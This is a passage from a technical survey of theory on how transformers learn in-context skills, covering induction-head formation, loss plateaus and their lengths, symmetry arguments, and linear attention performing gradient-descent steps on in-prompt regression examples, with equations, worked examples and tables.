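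A two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks went through the three strategies in this order. The loss dropped quickly at first, then stayed near the unigram level for a long time, while the model's predictions were closer to the unigram strategy's than to the bigram strategy's. The loss then dropped again, and afterward the attention patterns were those of an induction head. A one-layer transformer's loss never dropped a second time. On chains where each token depends on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. Models with one head per layer did not get past the bigram stage.

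To test whether the unigram stage helps or delays learning the bigram solution, Edelman and colleagues also trained on chains where single-symbol counts predict no better than guessing. With two symbols, this happens when each has the same probability of switching to the other. Models trained on these chains learned faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains, which suggests that the unigram solution delays the bigram solution. But bigrams are also more informative in these chains, which may explain part of the speed-up. If the shared switching probability is uniform between 0 and 1, bigrams lower the loss by 0.19 compared with guessing, whereas in the original data they lower it by only 0.08 compared with unigrams.

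### Two gradient steps in a minimal model

For the theory, Edelman and colleagues drop the softmax and reduce the model to a matrix $W$, which compares tokens, and a list of weights $v_m$, one for looking back $m$ places. The current token $x_t$ gives position $s$ the score

$$\sum_{m \ge 0} v_m\, W(x_t, x_{s-m}),$$

and the logit of a symbol is the sum of the scores at all positions that hold it. The bigram strategy corresponds to $v_1 = 1$, all other $v_m = 0$, and $W$ equal to the identity. If instead only $v_0$ is nonzero and all entries of $W$ are equal, the model simply counts symbols.

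All weights start at the same small constant. For two symbols, the first gradient step raises the entries of $W$ for equal symbols about four times as much as those for different symbols, which is the right direction. The same step barely helps $v$. It raises $v_0$ most and the other entries less with distance, because fewer positions have a token that far behind them. $v_1$ becomes the largest entry only at the second step, when $W$ already has larger entries for equal symbols. If the first step changes $W$ too little, $W$ stays nearly uniform and $v$ puts the most weight on the current token, which is close to the unigram solution.

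The second step also raises $v_3$, $v_5$ and the entries for the other odd distances, although only $v_1$ is useful in the end. The mixture of repeating and alternating sequences in the example for Nichani and colleagues' theorem produces the same odd-distance pattern, because the two kinds of sequence cancel out at even distances. Edelman and colleagues also found this pattern in real transformers, shortly before the second drop.

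The minimal model explains the order of learning better than the length of the plateau. In experiments, it spent little or no time at the unigram solution, even though it can represent that solution. The proof that two steps reach the bigram solution also relies on changing the data between the steps, from random chains to selected chains that carry the most information.

### Why the gradient almost vanishes at simpler solutions

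*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why training can linger at such solutions. It considers sequences where each token depends on the previous $n-1$ tokens, again with a new rule for each sequence. A $k$-gram estimator counts which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last $k-1$ tokens. Unigrams and bigrams are the cases $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. In an experiment with $n = 4$, the test loss plateaued at the losses of these estimators.

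For any model that predicts probabilities $\hat p$ when the true ones are $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a weight $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb E\left[\sum_y \big(\hat p(y) - p(y)\big)\, \frac{\partial \ln \hat p(y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right].$$

The first factor is the error, and the second is how much a small change in the weight would alter the prediction. The gradient can be zero even when the error is not. For example, take a chain with two symbols, where $B$ follows $A$ with probability 0.6 and follows $B$ with probability 0.8. In the long run, a quarter of the symbols are $A$ and three quarters are $B$, so the unigram strategy always predicts $B$ with probability 0.75. This is 0.15 too high after $A$ and 0.05 too low after $B$. Since $B$ is three times as common, the errors average to zero. A weight change therefore lowers the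 loss to first order only if it shifts the prediction by different amounts after $A$ and after $B$.

More generally, the gradient is exactly zero if the model predicts the correct probabilities given only the last few tokens, and every small weight change alters its predictions in a way that depends only on those tokens and the sequence's rule. For each $k$-gram estimator, Varre and colleagues construct weights that implement it in a two-layer transformer with orthogonal embeddings, and prove that the gradient at those weights tends to zero as the sequence length and the weights grow without limit. Long sequences make the counts match the true probabilities. Large weights saturate the softmax, so small changes in the scores no longer affect the attention.

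This theorem describes the loss at particular points. It shows that gradient descent would be slow near them, but it doesn't show whether training reaches them, in what order, or how long it takes to leave. The initial weights in Chen and colleagues' staged proof, which assign each head its own distance, avoid these slow stages.

### A plateau of known length

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, calculate the length of a plateau from start to finish. Each input consists of $L$ independent standard normal numbers, and the model must output two numbers,

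$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, x_{L-2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+\alpha} \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} \pi_s x_s ,$$

where the weights $\pi_s$ are the softmax of $w^2 x_L x_{s-1}$. The first output always copies the number two places before the last. Wang and colleagues call it a 4-gram because it uses a fixed rule on the last three tokens. The second is a soft version of an induction head, as it looks for numbers similar to the last one and averages what followed them.

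The first layer trains alone until it copies the previous token, and then stays frozen. In the second layer, one head learns each output, and all its weights train jointly by gradient flow from a small value $\sigma$. For large $L$, training has four phases:

1. Within a time that does not depend on $L$, the 4-gram loss falls to 1 per cent of its initial value, while the induction loss keeps at least 99 per cent.
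2. The induction loss stays on a plateau.
3. It drops to 1 per cent.
4. Both losses converge to zero, the 4-gram loss at a rate of $1/t$ and the induction loss exponentially.

The plateau lasts for a time of order

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L\, \ln(1/\sigma)}{w^2} .$$

Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau twice as long, and so does starting from $\sigma = 0.0001$ instead of 0.01. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long.

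The logarithm comes from the product of a query weight and a key weight in the induction head. Both start at $\sigma$ and stay equal, so they grow exponentially, like $u$ and $v$ in the toy calculation. The 4-gram head has a single positional weight in place of this product, which moves at full speed from the start. The other factors arise because the induction part contributes little to the loss, only about $1/\big((1+\alpha)^2 L\big)$ at the start.

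In this model, the simpler task does not delay the harder one. The two heads produce separate outputs and share no trainable weights in the second stage, so the plateau would last as long if the 4-gram part were removed from the loss. The theorem also leaves out the interaction between the two layers, because the first layer is already perfect when the second starts training.

### How symmetry shrinks the problem

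To follow both layers at once, a proof needs some way to reduce the number of weights. Symmetry provides one. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and a $2 \times 2$ matrix $W$ that compares them. Suppose that swapping the labels leaves the data distribution unchanged, so that $a\,b\,b\,a$ is as likely as $b\,a\,a\,b$. Let $P$ be the matrix that swaps two coordinates. Relabelling the tokens is equivalent to replacing $W$ by $PWP^\top$, so the two matrices have the same population loss:

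$$L(PWP^\top) = L(W) \quad\text{for every } W, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \nabla L(PWP^\top) = P\,\nabla L(W)\,P^\top .$$

If $W$ itself does not change under the swap, the gradient at $W$ doesn't change either. Both then have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & y \\ y & x \end{pmatrix},$$

and a gradient step preserves this form. The same argument works for every pair of tokens in a larger vocabulary. All diagonal entries stay equal, and so do all the others, so for 1,000 tokens two numbers replace a million.

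Matrices of this form make up an invariant subspace, so training that starts there stays there. The argument needs the exact population gradient and a symmetric start, because a random batch of data favours some tokens by chance and random initial weights break the symmetry.

### An induction head with three numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to joint training. Each sequence lists $N$ items, each followed by its label, then repeats one of the items, and the model must output that item's label. Items, labels and positional encodings are random vectors of dimension $D$, except that each label's positional encoding is a fixed rearrangement of its item's, so the first layer can learn which label belongs to which item.

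The model has two softmax attention layers, each with one merged key-query matrix and no value matrix. Each layer appends its output to the existing vectors, and a final matrix produces the answer. The three trainable matrices have $28D^2$ entries in total, or 280,000 for $D = 100$.

Here the symmetry is rotation instead of relabelling. If the data distribution stays the same when all items, all labels or all positional encodings rotate, the gradient must also stay the same. Multiples of the identity are the only square matrices that no rotation changes. So if training starts from zero weights and uses the squared population loss, each block of the three matrices remains zero, a multiple of the identity, or a combination of the identity and the fixed rearrangement. This leaves 19 numbers, whatever $D$ and $N$ are: three in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output matrix.

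In experiments, three of the 19 grew much larger than the rest, and these three form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained only those three, the curves looked almost the same and the loss dropped slightly earlier. They then proved how long each takes to reach ½ under gradient flow from zero.

| Number | What it controls | Time to reach ½ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | Output of the token that the second layer retrieves | of order $N$ |
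| $\beta$ | Match between the last item and the items copied by the first layer | of order $N^2$ |
| $\alpha$ | Attention from each label to its item | of order $N^2$ |

The numbers always reach ½ in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. Bietti and colleagues imposed this order in their three-step proof, but here it arises even though all three train together.

At first the attention is uniform, and the correct label makes up about $1/(2N)$ of the average that reaches the output. This gives $\gamma$ a gradient of order $1/N$. For $N = 100$, $\gamma$ reaches ½ after about 70 units of time, but uniform attention can lower the loss only from 1 to 0.995. The gradient of $\beta$ contains two factors of about $1/N$. One is the matching item's share of the first layer's average at the correct label, and the other is that label's share of the second layer's attention. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have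 grown, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and grows quickly.

Doubling the number of pairs thus makes the induction head take about four times as long to form, which is close to what Zucchet and colleagues measured in their two-layer experiments.

The timing theorem assumes that the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, which requires $D \ge 2N$, and that the final item always comes from the last pair. It also assumes that the other 16 numbers stay at zero. The evidence that these numbers hardly matter comes from experiments. A more standard transformer, with separate query, key and value matrices and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, also learned weights dominated by the same three operations, plus some noise.

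### A larger class of tasks

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Musat and colleagues extend the method from one task to a class they call block-list tasks. The input is a list of short blocks of tokens, and the model must predict how the last block continues. For example, if the blocks are $[a\,b]$, $[g\,h]$, $[c\,d]$, $[g]$, the answer is $h$. The class also includes in-context $n$-grams, which use longer blocks, and recall in several steps, which uses chains such as $a\,b$, $b\,c$.

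The theorem makes three assumptions about the data and three about the architecture. In the data, common tokens come in fixed pairs, such as "salt" and "pepper", and all pairs are interchangeable. Each block has a random positional offset, as if irrelevant text separated it from the next. Rare tokens get new random embeddings in every sequence, so the model cannot memorise them. In the architecture, embeddings are orthonormal, meaning orthogonal and of length 1, each head merges its key and query matrices into one, and the value and projection matrices are fixed so that every head writes into its own directions.

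The formal version also requires the embeddings of common tokens to sum to zero, which is impossible for orthogonal vectors. Subtracting the mean from orthogonal embeddings leaves them at equal angles slightly above 90 degrees. Relabelling still acts as a rotation on such vectors, so the symmetry argument should still hold despite this error.

Under these assumptions, a few elementary comparisons span an invariant subspace. For blocks of two tokens, a head can attend to the same token, the token's usual partner, the same position or the previous position. It can apply each comparison to the original tokens or to what earlier heads have copied. A model with two layers and one head per layer has 4 such combinations in the first layer, 16 in the second and 8 in the output matrix, for a total of 28 coordinates. A third layer raises the total to 100. These counts do not depend on the vocabulary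 size or the embedding dimension.

Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights start in this subspace, as they do when all trainable matrices are zero, population gradient descent keeps them there. They do not prove that the subspace is attractive, meaning that weights from a random start move towards it. Their result therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights would return to the subspace after a small perturbation.

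In their experiments, randomly initialised weights became more aligned with the subspace during training. They also trained deeper models on two-step recall, projected the weights onto the subspace and removed every coordinate that made no difference to performance. This left a readable circuit, with a few extra coordinates that raised accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. The proof with trainable value matrices is so far only a sketch.

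### Recalling from the context or from the weights

A model can often predict a common token's successor without using the context, because its weights store the usual pair. This is called in-weights learning, and it competes with in-context learning to reduce the same prediction errors. In the two-layer model, one coordinate $\delta$ is enough to output the usual partner of the current token, whereas the induction head needs three. In the experiments of Musat and colleagues, $\delta$ finished growing well before the induction head's three coordinates had changed much.

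Memorised pairs fail in two cases: when the current token is rare, which happens with frequency $f_r$, and when a common token has an unusual partner in this text, which happens with frequency $f_v$. Once $\delta$ is large, the remaining data produce almost no error and so no gradient. The gradient for the induction head shrinks by the factor

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v ,$$

up to terms that vanish for a large vocabulary and a large enough $\delta$. With 10 per cent rare tokens and 10 per cent unusual partners, the factor is 0.19, so the induction head gets about a fifth of the gradient. If both frequencies are zero, it gets none.

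The formula can hold only while the induction head is weak. Once the head predicts well on its own, its gradient is close to zero, but a confident wrong prediction from memory would still create a large gradient. The result for the early phase fits Bietti and colleagues' finding that training on random successors improves recall.

Repetition instead increases the induction head's gradient. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a context with many more than $b$ blocks, the gradient is $b$ times as large, because every occurrence provides the same evidence while the other blocks cancel out on average. Zucchet and colleagues found the same factor for a single attention layer. If the two effects multiply, five occurrences would roughly make up for the factor of 0.19.

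### Which induction head wins

A model with three layers of one head each can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the initial values of two weights and recorded which of these circuits formed during training. The weight $\beta$ makes the second layer match tokens copied by the first, and $\beta''$ makes the third layer match tokens copied by the second.

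| Layers in the circuit | Initial weights that favoured it | Its own matching weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | large $\beta$ and large $\beta''$ | $\beta$ |
| 1 and 3 | large $\beta$ | neither of the two |
| 2 and 3 | large $\beta''$ | $\beta''$ |

Which circuit dominates therefore depends on more than the initial size of its own weights. Circuits 1–2 and 1–3 both need the first layer to copy previous tokens, so a large $\beta$ can help 1–3 by strengthening this shared part. Circuit 2–3 uses the second layer for copying and the third for matching those copies, which interferes with both of the others. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta''$ helps 1–2 because the growing 2–3 circuit hinders 1–3. They support this with training curves from twelve random starts, but have no theorem that predicts which circuit will dominate.

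### The most probable attention pattern

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, which doesn't model gradient descent. They calculate which attention pattern is most probable after a model has seen $P$ training sequences. They start with a probability distribution over the weights and use Bayes' rule to update it with the data. A pattern is highly probable if it fits the data and many settings of the weights produce it.

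Their task isolates the first half of an induction head. One attention layer receives $L$ random tokens and must output, at each position, the previous token. The symmetry of the task suggests an attention matrix of the form

$$G = c_1\, \frac{\mathbf J}{L} + c_2\, \frac{G^*}{\sqrt L},$$

where $\mathbf J$ is a matrix of ones and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. The most probable pattern then depends on two numbers, one for uniform attention and one for copying.

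With softmax attention, the calculation gives a first-order phase transition. Two separate attention patterns are locally most probable, one nearly uniform and one close to copying. As $P$ grows, the most probable pattern overall jumps from the first to the second. In the example that Lavie and colleagues compute, this happens at about 300 sequences, and the loss drops sharply at the same point. Linear attention has no such jump. The model first ignores the context, then begins to attend uniformly at a second-order transition, where the attention grows continuously from zero, and finally shifts gradually towards copying.

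The stages resemble those of Edelman and colleagues, since uniform attention gives unigram statistics and attention to one position gives bigram statistics. But here the stages appear as the amount of data $P$ increases, not as training proceeds. The theory describes the end result for each $P$, in a limit of very large embedding dimension, long sequences and noisy labels. Sampling from the Bayesian distribution and ordinary training with Adam both confirmed the transition. Training did not follow the slope of the Bayesian landscape, because gradient descent changes the attention pattern only indirectly, through the weights.

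Lavie and colleagues add that timescales of order $L$ and $L^2$, like those of Muşat and colleagues, cannot distinguish a jump to a new attention pattern from a fast but continuous change, because both can have the same timescale.

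## Learning linear regression from examples in the prompt

An induction head copies a token that is already in the context. In-context learning also covers tasks where the answer is not in the prompt and the model has to work it out from examples. Theorists mostly study this with linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, where the inputs are $d$-dimensional vectors and $y_i = w^\top x_i$. Each prompt has its own $w$, so memorising one $w$ does not help with the next prompt. The correct answer is $w^\top x_q$.

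The usual data model draws $w$ from a standard normal distribution and the inputs from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$. Each pair becomes a single token, with the label written below the input:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the last column takes the place of the missing answer.

### A step of gradient descent inside one layer

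*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) shows that one layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs $x_1 = (1,0)$, $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (0,2)$, $y_2 = 2$, which the weights $w = (2,1)$ fit exactly. The query is $(3,1)$, so the correct answer is 7.

Ordinary gradient descent would start from the guess $\hat w = (0,0)$ and reduce the squared error on the two pairs, $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (\hat w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$. A step of size 1 gives

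$$\hat w = \frac1N \sum_i y_i x_i = \tfrac12\big[(2,0) + (0,4)\big] = (1,2),$$

and the prediction for the query is $3 + 2 = 5$.

An attention layer makes the same prediction if its key-query matrix compares only the inputs and its output weights pass on only the labels. Here the scores are $x_1^\top x_q = 3$ and $x_2^\top x_q = 2$. Multiplying each label by its score and averaging gives $\tfrac12(2 \times 3 + 2 \times 2) = 5$. The two calculations always agree because both equal $\frac1N \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_q$.

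This step is separate from the gradient descent that trains the transformer, which changes the weights over many prompts. The layer performs the inner step each time the model processes a prompt, without changing the weights. The vector $(1,2)$ appears only through its effect on the prediction and is not stored anywhere. The size of the inner step is stored in the weights, so training can tune it.

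To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer with Adam, mostly on prompts of 10 pairs with 10-dimensional inputs. After one rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The trained and constructed layers also made nearly the same errors on inputs from a wider range than in training, where a single gradient step of fixed size works badly.

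A stack of $K$ layers could take $K$ such steps, but trained models with several layers did better than $K$ steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them by also multiplying the inputs by $I - \gamma \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ at every step, where $\gamma$ is a small tuned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the two inputs in the example go from lengths 1 and 2 to lengths 0.9 and 1.2, so one step size suits both directions better.

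### What training provably converges to

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that gradient flow reaches a solution of this kind. Their model is one layer of linear attention with a merged key-query matrix and a merged value-projection matrix. The two matrices are trained jointly on the population squared loss.

Only two parts of these matrices matter in the end: the $d \times d$ block $A$ of the key-query matrix that compares inputs, and the single output weight $u$ that passes on the label. The other entries start at zero, and those that could affect the prediction stay there. The prediction is

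$$\hat y = u \left(\frac1N \sum_{i} y_i x_i\right)^{\!\top} A\, x_q ,$$

and gradient flow obeys

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = u\Lambda^2 - u^2\, \Gamma\Lambda A \Lambda, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Lambda^2 A^\top - u\, \Gamma \Lambda A \Lambda A^\top\big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I .$$

At the start, $u = \sigma$ and $A$ is $\sigma$ times a matrix of norm 1, which can be a random matrix multiplied by its own transpose and rescaled. The theorem requires $\sigma^2 \|\Gamma\| \sqrt d < 2$, where $\|\Gamma\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. For 20-dimensional inputs with $\Lambda = I$ and 40 pairs per prompt, $\sigma$ must be below 0.54, so the initial weights need not be tiny. The theorem restricts their form much more than their size, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave other random initializations to future work.

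The loss is not convex, because $u$ and $A$ multiply each other, and at zero weights the gradient vanishes. The condition on $\sigma$ makes the initial loss lower than that of a model that always outputs zero. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so it cannot end up at zero weights. The rest of the proof shows that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss, which forces convergence to a global minimum. There $uA = \Gamma^{-1}$, and for a test prompt with $M$ pairs the trained model outputs

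$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \left(\frac1M \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\right).$$

This is again one step of gradient descent, but with a different step size in each direction. In the two-pair example, the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ has ½ and 2 on its diagonal. If $\Gamma$ were this matrix, its inverse would turn $(1,2)$ into $(2,1)$, and the prediction would be exactly 7. Ordinary least squares makes this correction with the covariance of the inputs in the current prompt, whereas the trained layer uses a fixed matrix that depends on the training distribution. This difference explains most of the layer's weaknesses.

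### How long the prompts must be

The error depends on the length of the training prompts and the length of the test prompt in different ways. For $\Lambda = I$, the formula of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett gives an average squared error, as a share of the variance of the correct answer, of

$$\frac{1}{\big(1 + \frac{d+1}{N}\big)^2} \left[\frac{d+1}{M} + \frac{(d+1)^2}{N^2}\right].$$

The table shows its values for $d = 20$.

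| Pairs per training prompt | 40 test pairs | 100 test pairs | 400 test pairs | Unlimited test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34% | 21% | 14% | 12% |
| 100 | 39% | 17% | 7% | 3% |
| 400 | 48% | 19% | 5% | 0.2% |

Longer test prompts make the average of $y_i x_i$ more accurate, but the error doesn't go to zero unless the training prompts get longer too. A model trained on short prompts learns to shrink its predictions because the averages in those prompts are noisy, and it still shrinks them when given more examples. A model trained on longer prompts shrinks its predictions less, which is why its error on short prompts is higher in the first column. For general $\Lambda$, the error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by an amount of order $1/M + 1/N^2$ if the dimension and $\Lambda$ are fixed.

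These errors are large for such an easy problem. The labels have no noise, so ordinary least squares recovers $w$ exactly from any 20 pairs with linearly independent inputs, whereas the one-layer model still has an error of 34 per cent with 40 pairs.

### Which changes in the data the model tolerates

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use the same formula to work out what happens when test prompts differ from training prompts.

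With long prompts, the model's predictions are close to those of the best linear predictor even when the relation between inputs and labels is new, including when the labels are noisy or nonlinear. For example, if $x$ is a single standard normal number and $y = x^3$, the model predicts roughly $3x$. The query can also come from a different distribution than the other inputs if the prompt is long. In a short prompt, the examples may not cover the query's direction. If $\Lambda = I$ and the query is orthogonal to every example, the output is zero.

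A change in the input distribution is more serious. If all inputs in a test prompt are twice as large as in training, their covariance is four times as large, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ no longer cancels it. The prediction is then about four times the correct answer, while least squares would be unaffected.

Training one layer of linear attention on prompts with different covariances does not fix this. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that gradient flow still reaches a global minimum when the covariance $\Lambda$ is diagonal and random, but even that minimum predicts poorly, because the layer must use the same matrix for all prompts. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and all prompts are very long, the best fixed multiplier is 1/3. The layer then predicts a third of the correct answer when the variance is 1 in every direction, and the correct answer only when the variance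 is 3.

Larger models handle changes in the input covariance better. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression. A model trained with a fixed covariance still predicted well on random covariances of a similar size, but failed when they were four or nine times as large. Training on random covariances helped, though not enough to match least squares at nine times the training scale. The error also jumped when test prompts were longer than training prompts. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspect the positional encodings, because training never updates those for positions beyond the training length.

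### Softmax attention with orthogonal inputs

With softmax, the scores no longer enter the prediction linearly, and the equations for $A$ and $u$ do not apply. *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) keeps the softmax and simplifies the inputs. Every input is one of $K$ orthonormal vectors, called features. The output weight is fixed at 1, the query cannot attend to itself, and gradient descent on the population loss trains the merged key-query matrix, starting from zero.

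This turns regression into a kind of recall. All copies of a feature in a prompt have the same label, so the model can answer by attending to the copies of the query and outputting their label. It never has to combine different inputs to estimate $w$. The solution works for any new $w$, but only if the query is also among the examples. The theorems assume prompts much longer than $K$, which ensures this.

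As in the proofs about stored facts, orthogonality keeps the scores from interfering with one another. When all features are about equally common, training has two phases. In the first, attention to the query's own feature rises from about $1/K$ to a constant share. In the second, it approaches 1 and the excess loss falls to $\varepsilon$. With step size $\eta$, the total number of steps is at most of order

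$$\frac{K^2 \ln K}{\eta} + \frac{K \ln (K/\sqrt\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon\, \eta} .$$

Doubling the number of features makes the bound on the first phase slightly more than four times as large.

If one feature is much more common than the rest, the model learns to answer queries about it first, within order $\ln(1/\sqrt\varepsilon)/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps, regardless of $K$. It learns the rare features later, after four phases instead of one. The bound on the time this takes is the same as in the balanced case, up to a constant factor.

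A small calculation shows why rare features need extra phases. Suppose one feature makes up half of all inputs and 50 others make up 1 per cent each. For a query with a rare feature, uniform attention puts half its weight on the common feature, which has the wrong label. The gradient lowers the common feature's score about ten times as fast as it raises the correct feature's score. Attention on the common feature therefore has to fall before attention can concentrate on the correct one. Rare queries also contribute little to the loss. At the start, the correct feature's score rises about 500 times as fast for common-feature queries as for queries with a given rare feature.

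### Several softmax heads

With ordinary inputs, a single softmax head has a more basic problem because it can only output a weighted average of the labels, times a fixed output weight. In the two-pair example both labels are 2, so the average is 2 for every query.

Two heads can avoid this. When the scores $s_i$ are small, softmax gives example $i$ a share of about $(1 + s_i - \bar s)/N$, where $\bar s$ is the mean score. A second head with the opposite scores gives it about $(1 - s_i + \bar s)/N$. Subtracting the second output from the first leaves $\frac2N\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\, y_i$. In a long prompt whose inputs average to zero, $\bar s$ is close to zero, so the difference is approximately the output of linear attention.

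*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds this arrangement in trained models. When training started from random weights, the key-query matrices became diagonal, the output weights passed on only the labels, and the heads split into two groups, one with positive key-query weights and one with negative. This pattern appeared early and lasted for the rest of training. The trained models also outperformed linear attention on prompts longer than those used in training.

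Siyu Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier analysed how softmax attention learns several tasks at once. Zhang, Singh and colleagues, who compared merged and separate key and query weights, report that Chen's group also found learning in stages but had to restrict the weights.

### One drop in the loss or several

Zhang, Singh and colleagues return to linear attention to describe the whole course of training. With merged weights and $H$ heads, the prediction is

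$$\hat y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} u_h\, \beta^\top A_h\, x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac1N \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

This is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the products of the entries of $\beta$ and $x_q$. Its gradient is zero only at zero weights and at the global minima, so from small initial weights the loss stays on one plateau and then drops once. All heads learn the same key-query matrix up to scale, so extra heads add nothing to the solution.

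When $\Lambda = I$, the model outputs $c(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$, and for very small initial weights the number $c(t)$ has an exact formula:

$$c(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt d\, t}}{\big(1 + \frac{d+1}{N}\big)\big(e^{2\sqrt d\, t} - 1\big) + \sqrt d/\sigma^2},$$

with time in suitable units and $\sigma$ the initial norm of each layer. For $d = 4$, $N = 31$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, $c$ has reached less than 1 per cent of its final value at $t = 1.2$, half of it at $t = 2.4$ and 99 per cent at $t = 3.7$.

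Training with separate key and query weights reaches the same final solution along a different path. In the simplest case, each head has a single key vector $k_h$ and a single query vector $q_h$, and the prediction is $\sum_h u_h\, \beta^\top k_h\, q_h^\top x_q$. The gradient is now also zero at intermediate solutions that use only some of the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. Each eigenvector is a direction in which the inputs vary independently of the other eigenvectors, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. There is one zero-gradient solution for each subset of the $d$ eigenvectors, so there are $2^d$ in total.

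Training from small initial weights passes through $d + 1$ of the fixed points. At the first, the model has learned none of the directions. It then learns them one at a time, from largest variance to smallest. Each time the loss drops, the weights of one head grow, and its key and query line up with the new direction. The time needed to learn a direction with variance $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$. The table gives the predicted losses for a case that Zhang, Singh and colleagues simulated, with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and 31 pairs per prompt.

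| Directions learned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Relative time to learn the next | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | – |

At each plateau the model does principal component regression, fitting a linear function using only the directions with the most variance. The earlier example had $w = (2,1)$ and the query $(3,1)$. If the prompt is long and its first coordinate varies more, the model outputs about 6 after the first drop, since it ignores the second coordinate, and about 7 after the second drop.

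The plateaus of the separate version also depend more strongly on the initial weights. Near zero, an output weight in a product of three factors grows roughly as $du/dt = \lambda^2 u^2$, so it stays near its initial value $u_0$ for a time of about $1/(\lambda^2 u_0)$. In the merged version this time grows only as $\ln(1/\sigma)$. Reducing the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles the length of the plateau in the merged version and multiplies it by about a hundred in the separate one.

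Zhang, Singh and colleagues prove which solutions have zero gradient. The order in which training visits these solutions and the equation for each drop in the loss rest partly on an assumed form of the weights, which their simulations matched closely. In experiments with softmax attention, they also observed one drop with merged weights and several with separate weights.

Real transformers lie between these two cases, since each head has several key and query vectors. These vectors share the head's output weight, so once this weight has grown for one direction, the head learns the next directions quickly. With 8-dimensional inputs, Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus with one key vector per head, four with two, and two with four.

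### Exact curves with a matrix of output weights

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, merge the key and query weights into one matrix and still find several drops in the loss. Their labels are vectors, $y = Wx$, so the output weight $u$ becomes a $d \times d$ matrix. Each eigenvector of the input covariance has its own output weight $p$ and its own key-query weight $q$. In the model with a single $u$, all directions share that weight, so they can all grow once it has grown.

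If $p$ and $q$ start equal, their product $a = pq$ follows a logistic curve,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2\lambda^2 a \left(1 - \frac{a}{a_\infty}\right), \qquad a_\infty = \frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)},$$

again with time in suitable units. A direction with half the variance takes about four times as long to learn, up to a logarithm. Adding up the curves gives the whole loss curve, with a plateau wherever some directions have finished and the next have barely begun. The final values agree with the limit that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found.

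The exact solution requires that the task matrices $W$, the input covariance and the trained weights share the same eigenvectors. Mainali and Teixeira build this into the data and the initial weights. Without it, the equations for different eigenvectors would not separate.

The number of trainable factors may also explain an apparent disagreement. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* reports similar dynamics for merged and separate weights, but its model has no trainable value matrix. Separating the key and query therefore increases the number of factors from one to two, compared with two to three in the model of Zhang, Singh and colleagues.

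The training data also affect the plateau. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), GPT-2 models trained on a mixture of linear functions, sparse linear functions and one simple kind of nonlinear function left the plateau sooner than models trained on any one of the three. Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that when some prompts reuse the same $w$, linear attention memorises that $w$ in its weights before it learns to regress in context.

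### Nonlinear functions

A layer of linear attention can only fit a linear function of the inputs it receives, but a feed-forward network can transform these inputs first. To fit $y = x^2$, for instance, the network could turn $x$ into the pair $(x, x^2)$, in which the function is linear. Von Oswald and colleagues show that a feed-forward network $m$ followed by linear attention can take a gradient step on

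$$\frac{1}{2N} \sum_i \| W m(x_i) - y_i \|^2 .$$

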